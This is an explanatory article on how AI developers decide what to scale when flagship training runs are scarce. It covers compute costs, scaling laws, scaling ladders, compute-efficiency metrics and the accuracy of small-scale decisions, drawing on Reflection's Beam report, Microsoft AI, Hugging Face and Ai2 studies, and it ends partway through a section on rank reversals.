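# Deciding what to scale when large training runs are scarce

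## What a large training run is and why few are made

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. During training, the program processes enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it to make each prediction a little better. Companies that build these models test thousands of changes to this process on small models, because small trials are cheap. A flagship run, the full-scale training run of a company's main model, occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and each company makes only a few a year. The company therefore has to choose the recipe for each flagship run (its architecture, data, optimizer settings and number format) mostly from the results of smaller runs.

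### The vocabulary of a run

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each one from those before it. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more selective body of text, often with much longer documents. Developers call the steps after that post-training. These include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to attempts that passed a check.

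A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which most layers hold many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. One such model is Beam, which the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection announced in October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in unusual detail how it was made. Beam has 256 experts in such a layer and uses eight for any one token, so only 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters are active, meaning that they take part in processing a given token. The cost of training depends on the active count.

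Developers track progress by the loss, which is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. They measure it on validation text, which they keep out of training. Reflection expresses it in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions. Lower is better, but the loss can't reach zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.

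Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, unlike parameters, which training finds. One of the most important is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment at each step. Beam trained for about 473,000 steps, each on about 50 million tokens. Its learning rate rose to a peak of about 0.00076 over the first 3,547 steps, then fell almost to zero. Another setting is the random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices, including the parameters' starting values. Two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different losses, so a small gap between two recipes may be due to chance.

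### Compute and the scaling law

Compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working backward from the error, to find how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, or 4. The formula leaves out the part of the attention mechanism (which relates tokens to one another) that involves no parameters; Reflection puts this at about 2% of the total for Beam's pretraining. D counts every token processed, repeats included. Beam's 23.8 trillion came from 13.7 trillion distinct ones.

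As compute grows, loss falls regularly enough that a simple curve fits it. Such a fitted formula is a scaling law, and the one Reflection uses is

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the validation loss of a model trained with compute C. The exponent b is negative, so C^b shrinks as compute grows, and the closer b is to zero, the more slowly the loss falls. The coefficient a is positive and scales the part of the loss that compute can remove. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. A developer estimates a, b and c by training several small models with the same recipe and fitting the curve to their compute and loss. Each recipe has its own values.

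If b were −0.1, a round number for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about a fifth, and halving that part would take about a thousand times the compute. Developers care about tiny differences in loss because a recipe that lowers the removable part by 1% would have about the same effect as 10% more compute.

That also means predictions must be very accurate. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes work by Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas, who collected 485 models from 40 families and fitted more than a thousand scaling laws to them. They found that noise from random seeds limits a forecast of a large model's loss to an error of about 4% at best, and they consider errors of up to 20% still useful for decisions. That is plausible for deciding the size of a budget, but much less so for choosing between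 two recipes that differ by 1%. If b is −0.1, a 4% error in the loss is at least as large as the effect of 50% more compute. A developer who compares variants of its own recipe side by side should do better, since much of the error will be common to both.

### What the Beam run cost

For Beam's pretraining the formula gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reflection used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks, which is at most 4.1 million chip-hours. Its more exact figure of 21.9 days gives 3.2 million. At the chips' rated peak, the run would have needed about 410,000 chip-hours. Real runs fall far short of the peak because chips wait for data, for one another and for repairs. Even when running steadily, Beam's training used 21% of the chips' rated capacity.

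The price of a chip-hour varies widely by buyer. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a page of hardware data from a chip research firm, lists $5.00 at retail and $2.31 for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. At the retail price, Beam's pretraining would cost about $16 million. Recent contracts are more expensive. Google agreed in 2026 to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly $11.50 per chip-hour, and at that rate the same run would cost $37 million. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, comes to only $5.30 per chip-hour. The chips in these contracts may not be GB300s, so $16 million to $37 million is a rough range for a company that rents.

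Beam's main reinforcement learning run used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks. That is about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as pretraining used. C = 6ND does not estimate this stage's compute well, because roughly four-fifths of the hardware was generating attempts at tasks while the rest did the training. At the same two prices, the two stages together cost between $50 million and $120 million, not counting mid-training or any experiments.

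### How companies divide their compute

The experiments generally cost more than the final runs. The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
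|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, come from documents they filed before going public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's estimated FLOP, an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and an assumed rate of chip use. They matched each period's spending to models released a quarter later. These estimates have wide error bars. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated total, and without that model family the company's share falls to about 12%. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of the company's cloud spending and did not count derisking runs, the trial runs developers make to prepare for final runs, as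 part of the final runs.

The other 90% of OpenAI's figure includes the cost of choosing a recipe, but it also covers synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never released, and the estimates do not separate these. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending. Still, the pattern holds across companies whose budgets differ more than twentyfold, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to OpenAI.

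Denain and Wu also checked whether followers put a larger share of their resources into final runs than leaders do, since a company that can learn from its rivals' results should need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Budgets have grown quickly since. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending for 2025 at about $9 billion. Epoch AI later reported that by 2026 the company had committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, roughly triple the year before. It is unknown whether final runs still take a tenth of R&D compute spending.

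### Why large runs are few

The price of a large training run only partly explains why few are made. Reflection pays SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month for computing capacity, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). On the estimates above, Beam's pretraining cost between a tenth and a quarter of one month's rent. The company could have afforded several such runs if it had used its chips for nothing else, but the same budget has to cover reinforcement learning, data preparation and the experiments used to decide what goes into the run. Companies with many users also spend a large share of it on serving their existing models.

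A company also can't always get more chips when it wants them. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described surge pricing in the rental market. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. Soon afterward, brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* described startups that had apparently rented too much. The shortage may be easing, at least for smaller buyers, but cheaper chips would do little about the other limits.

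Few large training runs are made partly because each one takes a long time. Beam's pretraining took 21.9 days, the two stages of mid-training almost four more, and reinforcement learning about four weeks. That is nearly eight weeks, not counting any gaps between stages, and the stages can't overlap because each needs the finished product of the one before. When a run fails, as some have, those weeks are lost.

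Staff attention is harder to price. Beam's pretraining stopped and restarted 103 times, about once every five hours, and the chips typically took about an hour to return to full speed. Reflection kept two people on call at all times and gave each launch a single owner. The newsletter Interconnects spoke with leaders at several top AI companies, and its *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* advises keeping the core modeling team small, because a company can add people to collect data or write evaluations but can hardly add more people to make the final decisions on architecture and data. Improvements to pretraining have to fit into a few runs a year, while post-training can take in improvements almost continuously.

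Even in post-training, most work happens at small scale. Interconnects gives figures for Tülu 3, a project of the nonprofit Ai2 that post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models. About 80% of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, about 19% used the 70-billion-parameter model, and only a handful of runs used the 405-billion-parameter model. The rule was to use the smallest model that gives a reliable signal.

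Competition also limits how long companies can spend on training. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 partly because a larger run would have taken more time, and OpenAI probably felt it could not spare that time with rivals so close. Competition also makes compute unequal. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. A company with less compute has to give up some combination of experiments, model size and service to users. If it cuts experiments, it knows less when it starts its flagship run.

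### One choice, no comparison

A developer might have ten proposed changes that each looked good on small models. It can include or leave out each one, so there are 1,024 possible recipes. Trying them all at Beam's scale would cost at least $16 billion for pretraining alone, so the developer trains one. It then knows how that recipe performed but has no direct evidence about the other 1,023.

Reflection tested Beam's recipe on a series of models of growing size before the flagship run, and reports that the finished base model matched its predicted performance. This is good evidence that the scaling law held for the chosen recipe, but it does not show whether a rejected recipe would have done better, or whether some change that helped the small models had stopped helping at 23.4 billion active parameters. The next flagship run will not answer these questions either, because the data, the chips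 and much of the recipe will have changed by then. A developer therefore never observes the alternatives at full scale and has to judge them from smaller models.

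## How labs test a change at growing scale before the full run

Developers compare recipes at several small scales and look for a trend that should continue to the flagship run. An ablation is an experiment that changes one part of a recipe and keeps the rest fixed. An ablation on one small model can mislead, because many improvements shrink as models grow. Large developers therefore repeat each ablation on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size that all follow one training rule. Each size is called a tier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes Reflection's ladder and cites Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) as the model for it. *MAI-Thinking-1* is the technical report on a reasoning model whose base, MAI-Base-1, has about 35 billion active parameters.

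### The tiers and their cost

Beam's ladder had tiers from about 300 million to about 6 billion active parameters, below the target of 23.4 billion. Within any one ablation, Reflection trained every tier on the same number of training tokens per active parameter. It also kept the ratio of width to depth constant. Microsoft AI's ladder is more constrained, because the number of layers determines the rest of a model's shape. Its models range from 365 million active parameters at 12 layers to 35.6 billion at 78. With such a rule, a trend across the tiers is more likely to come from scale than from the shape chosen for one tier. Reflection found little signal in models below 0.5 billion active parameters, so results from its smallest tier probably had very little influence on its decisions.

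The ladder is affordable because compute falls quickly as models shrink. If every tier trains on r tokens per parameter, then D = rN, and the usual estimate becomes

C = 6ND = 6rN²

If tokens per parameter stay fixed, halving a model's size cuts its training cost to a quarter. At the roughly 1,000 tokens per parameter used in Beam's flagship run, a run at 6 billion parameters would cost (6/23.4)², or about 7%, of what the flagship did, and a run at 0.5 billion would cost about 1/2,200. Beam's pretraining cost an estimated $16 million to $37 million, so the larger run would cost roughly $1 million to $2.4 million and the smaller one $7,000 to $17,000. A developer can afford hundreds of runs at 0.5 billion but has to ration those at 6 billion.

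Microsoft AI also shortens the runs, training most architecture ablations on 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, compared with 500 to 1,000 in a main run. By the formula above, training one model at each of its four smallest tiers, which go up to 2.6 billion active parameters, would then take 0.1% to 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain MAI-Base-1. But the developer then has to extrapolate in training length as well as in size. A change that mostly speeds up early learning may look better in a short run than in a long one.

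### Settings that change with size

A comparison across tiers is fair only if every tier trains with suitable settings. The best learning rate depends on the size of the model and the length of the run, so a rate tuned at one tier would handicap the others. Reflection predicted the best peak learning rate, η, with the formula

η = K · N^(−α) · D^(−0.32) · B^0.5

where B is the batch size, the amount of text in each training step. Reflection took the exponents for D and B from earlier research, confirmed the first in a study of its own, and fitted K and α to runs on the lower tiers. By this formula, ten times as many tokens call for about half the learning rate.

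Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, also needs a value for every tier. Testing every combination of six learning rates and six weight decays would take 36 runs per tier. Reflection needed only six because it worked out how the two settings interact. Weight decay shrinks a parameter matrix and the training updates enlarge it until the two effects balance. Each step then changes the matrix by a fraction √(2λ) of its size, where λ is the weight decay, regardless of the learning rate. For Beam's peak weight decay of about 0.00018, this fraction is 1.9%. Reflection varied the fraction directly by multiplying the learning rate by a factor and the weight decay by the square of that factor. It then found that varying the learning rate alone hardly changed the loss, so it didn't need a second search.

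A new architecture may need different settings from the baseline, and reusing the baseline's settings can then make it look worse than it is. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public ladder of five compute budgets and lets researchers choose how thoroughly to search for better settings. Reusing the baseline's settings takes five runs. Trying four to six model sizes at each budget takes 20 to 30. Tuning the learning rate and batch size for each of those on a four-by-four grid takes 320 to 480. Reusing the baseline's settings is reasonable when the new architecture resembles the baseline. *ArchSpace* compares only finished runs, because the ranking of two models can change as the learning rate decays toward the end. A developer therefore can't safely save money by stopping every test halfway.

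### Turning a difference in loss into compute

A fall in loss of 0.002 bits per byte means little by itself. Reflection therefore converts it into compute. It first fits the scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c to the baseline recipe, separately for each set of validation text. It then calculates how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the loss L of the changed recipe, and divides by the compute C that the changed recipe used. The result is the change's compute efficiency:

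CE = (1/C) · ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30% more compute to do as well.

Suppose that b is −0.15 and that a change lowers the removable part of the loss, L − c, by 1% without using more compute. Then C and a cancel, leaving

CE = 0.99^(1/−0.15) = 0.99^(−6.67) ≈ 1.07

Reflection found that compute efficiency has to differ by more than 5% to be distinguishable from the noise of random seeds and sampling. This change would barely exceed that threshold. A fall of 0.5% would give a compute efficiency ratio of 1.03, which Reflection could not distinguish from noise.

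The constant c, the loss at unlimited compute, can't be observed, but errors in estimating it have a limited effect on CE within the range of the ladder. For small changes, the logarithm of CE is roughly the fall in loss divided by |b|(L − c), which is the slope of the baseline curve plotted against the logarithm of compute. The measured tiers determine that slope fairly directly. If a fit makes c too high, it also makes b too steep, and the two errors mostly cancel. They no longer cancel when the developer extends the curve far beyond its largest tier.

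How closely the curve fits matters everywhere, because a small error in loss can correspond to a much larger difference in compute. The scaling laws of Wang and colleagues missed the losses of the runs used to fit them by an average of about 0.25%. If compute could remove only a third of the loss, that error would be 0.75% of the removable part. With b at −0.15, this corresponds to a 5% difference in compute, as much as Reflection's noise threshold.

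### What a change has to pass

Reflection accepts a change to the training recipe, data mixture or number format if the change reliably raises compute efficiency across the tiers without harming training stability or benchmark scores.

The trend across model sizes can matter more than the average. One change might have a compute efficiency of 1.20 at 0.5 billion parameters, 1.13 at 1.5 billion and 1.07 at 6 billion, while another goes from 1.06 to 1.07 to 1.08. The first has the higher average, but it has lost about two-thirds of its gain over a twelvefold increase in size and may lose the rest before 23 billion. The second is probably the better choice for the flagship run. Some changes even turn from helpful to harmful as models grow.

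Data changes can exceed the threshold by a wide margin. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, replacing an open-source classifier of web-page quality with Reflection's own gave an average compute efficiency of 1.35 on general web text. Reflection also measured the loss on code and scientific text as a control, because a change to English web data should have little effect there. Sampling the better pages more often, instead of sampling all retained pages equally, added about another 10%.

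Poor benchmark results can also lead a lab to reject an apparent improvement. Removing certain learned scaling factors from the attention layers would have strictly limited the scores those layers compute, which helps keep training stable. But Reflection kept the factors because it observed that models without them did worse on texts longer than the ones they had trained on.

Compute efficiency also does not account for how fast real chips can run a recipe. Microsoft AI alternates layers that contain experts with ordinary layers, and tested this against the more common design with experts in every layer. The common design, with one expert shared by all tokens, had a compute efficiency of 1.03. Its efficiency was 0.82 when measured by training time instead of compute, meaning the alternating design took 82% as long to reach the same loss. Microsoft AI kept the alternating design. It still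 uses FLOP for most comparisons, because engineers have spent years speeding up established designs, which would put every new idea at a disadvantage in a comparison based on time.

Labs don't always choose the option with the highest compute efficiency. Microsoft AI found that 512 experts per layer gave about 1.2 times the compute efficiency of 256, and 1,024 gave about 1.35 times. It still chose 512 because it also wanted training and serving to be efficient.

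Developers disagree about what to measure on small models. Microsoft AI measures loss on nearly 40 test sets that it keeps out of training, and gives code half the total weight. It avoids multiple-choice benchmarks on small models because models learn to handle that format only at surprisingly large scale. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to training the small open model SmolLM3, recommends benchmarks as well as loss, because training on Wikipedia, for example, gives a lower loss than training on web pages but not necessarily a more capable model. Hugging Face avoids the format problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the answers in the question.

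Some effects of a change appear only after later stages of training. Microsoft AI let the learning rate of MAI-Base-1 fall to a tenth of its peak, where a hundredth is more common, because this improved the results after reinforcement learning. Developers can't detect such a benefit with a ladder of pretraining runs unless they also post-train some of the models.

### Making small runs repeat their data

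A flagship run often goes through its best data several times because there isn't enough of it. Beam trained on 8.4 trillion tokens of code drawn from 3.6 trillion distinct ones, so it used each token about 2.3 times on average. A model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture and the same number of tokens per parameter, would need only about 180 billion tokens of code and would hardly repeat any. Testing on the small model therefore makes strict filters look better than they would be in the flagship run. Keeping only the best tenth of the code would improve the small model's data and still leave it plenty, but the flagship run would have to go through that tenth more than twenty times.

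Reflection addresses this with data-limited subsampling, which shrinks the available data in proportion to the length of each tier's run. At 0.5 billion parameters, the pool of code would shrink to about 78 billion tokens, and the model would go through it about 2.3 times, as the flagship does. Microsoft AI reduces its data sources for the same reason when it tests data on its ladder.

Microsoft AI finds that redundant text does more harm as models get larger, so a small run may understate the harm of repetition in the flagship even when both make the same number of passes over their data. Reflection found that the best filter also changed with scale. It sorted English web text into twenty bands by quality and tried keeping different numbers of them. The smallest models did best with the top three bands and the largest with the top six. Because the flagship run would be much longer than any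 of these tests, Reflection kept nine bands, or 45% of the web tokens. The tests supported keeping more bands at larger scale, but Reflection chose nine by judging how far the trend would continue.

### Why changes that pass singly can fail together

An ablation measures the effect of one change on the current baseline, but the flagship recipe combines many changes. If ten changes each had a compute efficiency of 1.07 and their gains multiplied, their combined efficiency would be 1.97. The actual figure will often be lower.

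Two changes may fix the same weakness, so that the second adds nothing once the first is in place. A change's benefit may also depend on the rest of the design. In Microsoft AI's tests, adding a shared expert raised the result for the design with experts in every layer from 0.94 to 1.03 but did little or nothing for the alternating design. The best method of spreading tokens among the experts depended on whether a full expert could reject tokens. If a lab tests enough proposals, a few will pass by luck, and their apparent gains will vanish in the next test.

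Reflection therefore periodically bundled many proposals and trained them together at the next-largest tier. If the result matched the projection, the bundle became the new baseline. This exposed conflicts between data, recipe and software while fixing them still took little compute. It also gave the mid-training and post-training teams a larger model on which to try their own methods. If a bundle misses its projection, though, the developer has to work out which of its many changes is responsible.

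Hugging Face recommends testing one change, adding it to the baseline if it works, and then testing the next change against the new baseline. This reveals a conflict between changes as soon as it occurs, but it is slower because the tests must run one after another. A developer with more compute can test changes individually and then run a leave-one-out analysis, which removes each change in turn from the combined recipe. With ten changes, that takes ten more runs.

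The gains from several rounds can add up to a large improvement. Microsoft AI reports that, compared with the second generation of its recipe, the third was 1.4 times as compute-efficient and the fourth was 1.69 times. The fifth, which became MAI-Base-1, was larger but stayed at 1.69 times.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests whether such gains last as compute grows. Its experiments removed widely used components, such as newer activation functions and learning-rate schedules, from a small model. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and the combined reduction from all those tested was less than a factor of ten. A model without any of the components introduced since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent as the full model, so the gains neither grew nor faded much over the range tested. This is reassuring for anyone who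 relies on a ladder, but these components had already survived years of use in large models, and new proposals have not.

### How other developers' tests compare

Developers differ in how closely their small tests resemble the full run. The table compares Beam and MAI-Base-1 with SmolLM3 and OLMo 2, an earlier open model from Ai2. The token ratios for the final runs are calculated from the published model sizes and token counts.

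| Final model | Active parameters in tests | Active parameters in final run | Tokens per parameter in tests | Tokens per parameter in final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 0.3 to 6 billion | 23.4 billion | constant across tiers | about 1,000 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.4 to 4 billion | 35 billion | mostly 100 to 200 for architecture | about 860 |
| SmolLM3 | 1 and 3 billion | 3 billion | about 45 and 33 | about 3,700 |
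| OLMo 2 13B | 0.2 to 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 20 to 200 | about 380 |

SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, was small enough for Hugging Face to run some tests on the full-size model. Those tests used 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 11 trillion in the final run. Most architecture tests trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took eight H100 chips about a day and a half. Full-size tests take too much compute for a much larger model. Hugging Face cites Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters; its Chinese developer, Moonshot, ran some ablations on a model with only 0.5 billion.

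Hugging Face's acceptance rule is looser than Reflection's and doesn't require a trend across model sizes. It considers a change "derisked" if tests show that it improves the abilities the developer wants, or brings another benefit such as faster inference without hurting performance too much. A change that hurts a small model can be ruled out, but one that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. Ruling out changes this way saves compute, but it would also discard any change that hurts small models and helps large ones.

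The SmolLM3 project ran more than 100 ablations, which took 115,200 chip-hours. The main run took 276,480, and a restart and debugging took another 46,080. The main run therefore used 63% of the total, far more than the 10% to 23% of R&D compute that Epoch AI estimated for three companies. The two measures aren't fully comparable, because Hugging Face counted only one project's pretraining and mid-training, leaving out post-training and abandoned models. The project also started from a recipe that had already worked for a smaller model. Its tests still missed a problem that appeared only in the full run and forced the restart.

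Microsoft AI, too, met some problems only in large runs. When it moved to 512 experts and doubled the number of chips to 8,192, the share of the chips' rated capacity in use fell from 22% to about 16%, a drop that a ladder measured in FLOP does not predict. Its engineers had to rework the software to raise the share to 20%.

### Predictions and results

Beam's base model matched a forecast of its loss, and the ladder's trend held over about four orders of magnitude in compute. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, using OLMo 2, that benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. They trained 16 small models, at four sizes and four training lengths, for less than 1% of the compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. They used each model's size and number of training tokens to predict its loss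 on the correct answers to a benchmark, then used an S-shaped curve to convert that loss into the share of questions the model would get right.

The 13-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against a prediction of 51.3%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 63.8% against a prediction of 52.7%. The predictions were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points across eight benchmarks. Few recipe changes would move a score by that much, so these predictions alone are too rough a basis for choosing between similar recipes.

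These forecasts may still be useful for comparing recipes, because a method that underestimates two recipes' scores by the same amount can still rank them correctly. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast was also about ten points too low for the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the error came from the method and not from chance. But Bhagia and colleagues tested only one recipe, at two sizes, so their results don't show whether the error would be the same for another recipe.

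### The missing failures

Most of this evidence comes from runs that went well enough to publish. Hugging Face complains that technical reports show what worked and leave out the failures and confusion along the way. Wang and colleagues similarly complain that companies rarely explain in public reports which architecture ideas they dropped. But Reflection mentions two alternatives to its attention design that were less effective at preventing training spikes or helping with long texts, and Microsoft AI published the numbers for the expert layouts it rejected.

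A handful of examples isn't enough to estimate how often a ladder misleads. That would require knowing how many changes passed every tier and then failed at a larger scale, and how many rejected changes would have succeeded there. Wang and colleagues ask contributors to their platform to record failed trials and publish their training logs, which would help with the first number. But their longest standard test trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, so even a complete record would only cover scales far below that of a flagship run.

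## When the winner at small scale loses at large scale

No developer can train every candidate recipe at flagship scale, but a research group can do so at about a billion parameters and compare the results with those from smaller models. Such studies measure decision accuracy, the share of recipe pairs in which the one that does better at small scale also does better at large scale.

### Close forecasts and correct choices

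Suppose the forecasts from small models are f_A and f_B for recipes A and B, and the large models then score y_A and y_B. The choice between the recipes is correct if f_A − f_B has the same sign as y_A − y_B. Decision accuracy is the share of all pairs of recipes for which this holds, and random guessing would give 50%.

Prediction error, the distance between a forecast and the result, can be small even when the forecasts lead to the wrong choice. Suppose A will score 60 and B will score 61. Forecasts of 60.6 for A and 60.4 for B miss by only 0.6 points each, but they wrongly favor A. Forecasts of 50 for A and 51 for B miss by ten points each, but they correctly favor B.

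*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) also shows, on real benchmarks, that developers can't rely on accurate forecasts alone as evidence that their small-scale experiments will identify the better option. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the forecast for a 13-billion-parameter model was off by 0.59%, yet comparisons between 60-million-parameter models identified the better of two training corpora only 65.8% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast was off by 8.44%, but the small-model comparisons were correct 94.5% of the time. The forecast errors and the corpus choices come from different experiments, so these figures compare benchmarks, not individual forecasts.

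### Twenty-five corpora, all trained to the end

The largest public test of such choices is Ai2's *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It compares models trained on 25 text corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. The corpora were well-known web collections and variants with different filters, different mixtures or some sources removed. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, the winner was the one whose billion-parameter models scored higher on average across ten multiple-choice benchmarks and the three seeds.

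Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus for the billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs. That is good accuracy for models that take roughly 2% as much compute to train, but it still means about 60 wrong choices out of 300. The 80% includes easy pairs, in which one corpus was much worse than the other, so a developer choosing between two versions of a good filter should expect a lower figure. Decision accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal corpora does little harm.

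Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes and comparing the extrapolated scores. None gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at a single size. This is surprising, because fitted curves, unlike a ranking at one size, can predict a change of order at larger sizes. The fits probably added about as much error as they removed, since each had to estimate several constants from a few noisy runs. The result is only weak evidence against a ladder like Reflection's, because the eight methods predicted benchmark scores, which are harder to extrapolate than loss, and the experiments stopped at a billion parameters.

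### Why some benchmarks support decisions

Decision accuracy varied widely between benchmarks. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the order on ARC Easy, which consists of simple science questions, with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target runs used. On BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions, they did little better than guessing until the billion-parameter target runs were under way.

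Heineman and colleagues explain much of this with two quantities:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores / mean score

Signal is the spread in benchmark scores among models trained on different corpora with similar compute, and noise is the variation in scores among checkpoints, saved copies of one model, from the end of a single run. Their ratio tracked decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79, though neither quantity did so alone. Measuring noise this way takes little compute because it needs no second run. Heineman and colleagues trained another 20 models with a billion parameters each, using different starting values or data orders, and found that benchmarks with noisy checkpoints also varied more from run to run.

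More questions don't always improve decision accuracy. When only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios were used, decision accuracy was 2.6 points higher than with the full benchmark. A separate audit had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, and half of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

The biggest improvement came from replacing the share of correct answers with the loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte. A 150-million-parameter model solves almost no competition mathematics problems, so its score on Minerva MATH is mostly chance, and decision accuracy was 51%. With bits per byte, it rose to 90%. But Heineman and colleagues also measured the large models in bits per byte, so the 90% refers to predicting which large model would assign higher probability to the correct answers, not which would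 solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict the latter. The probabilities that small models gave to correct answers predicted which large model would score higher about 80% of the time on two coding benchmarks, but barely more often than chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

### What changes the order

A rank reversal is a change of order between two options as scale grows, and the plainest cause is a pair of loss curves that cross. Suppose that recipe A has a scaling exponent of −0.150 and recipe B one of −0.155, that both have the same loss at unlimited compute, and that in a test at 0.5 billion parameters A's removable loss is 3% lower. With k times the compute of that test, the ratio of A's removable loss to B's is

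0.97 × k^0.005

This reaches 1 at k ≈ 440. A flagship run like Beam's uses about 2,200 times the compute of the small test, and at that scale A's removable loss is 0.8% higher than B's. A's compute efficiency relative to B has fallen from about 1.22 to 0.95. A second test at 6 billion parameters would have given some warning, because A's lead would already have shrunk to 0.6%.

Experiments on tiny models have shown the winner changing as scale increases. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), for example, 36 passes over the data beat 24 at 35 million parameters but lost at 80 million. More often, an advantage shrinks without reversing. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, long the standard algorithm for adjusting parameters, with ten alternatives. To reach the same loss,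 AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion.

A poorly tuned baseline can produce a false winner. Wen and colleagues took a GPT-3 training recipe that many optimizer papers had used as their baseline and changed only its learning rate, which made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Several of those papers had reported twofold gains for their own methods, but no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Tuning may also explain part of the decline in gains at larger scale. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites another study that found a gain of about 1.4 times with carefully scaled settings, and estimates that differences in tuning the baseline can shift a measured gain by 0.2 to 0.3, which is about the size of the whole decline.

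Badly chosen hyperparameters also hurt small models most. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with random hyperparameters and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. Comparisons without tuning are therefore least reliable at small scale.

Seed noise can reverse the ranking of two recipes even when scale has no real effect on it. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points on most benchmarks for some corpora, even at a billion parameters. With that much noise and a single run of each recipe, a recipe that is truly 1 point worse scores higher about 36% of the time. Averaging three runs of each lowers this to about 27%. *DataDecide* found that many trends crossed but could not easily distinguish true crossings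 from noise.

Training length matters as well as size. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the Muon optimizer did best in shorter runs, but two others, Soap and Kron, overtook it at about 160 tokens per parameter. Flagship runs now use several times that ratio. Benchmark scores can also favor a different recipe from the one with the lowest loss, especially when the recipes use different data.

### A one-percent error that reversed the ranking

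Wang and colleagues, who proposed the public ladder *ArchSpace*, tested a scaling law outside its range by fitting it to their ladder runs, freezing its coefficients and predicting the loss of new runs. For four runs with up to ten times the ladder's largest budget but a similar number of tokens per parameter, every prediction was within 0.5% of the actual loss.

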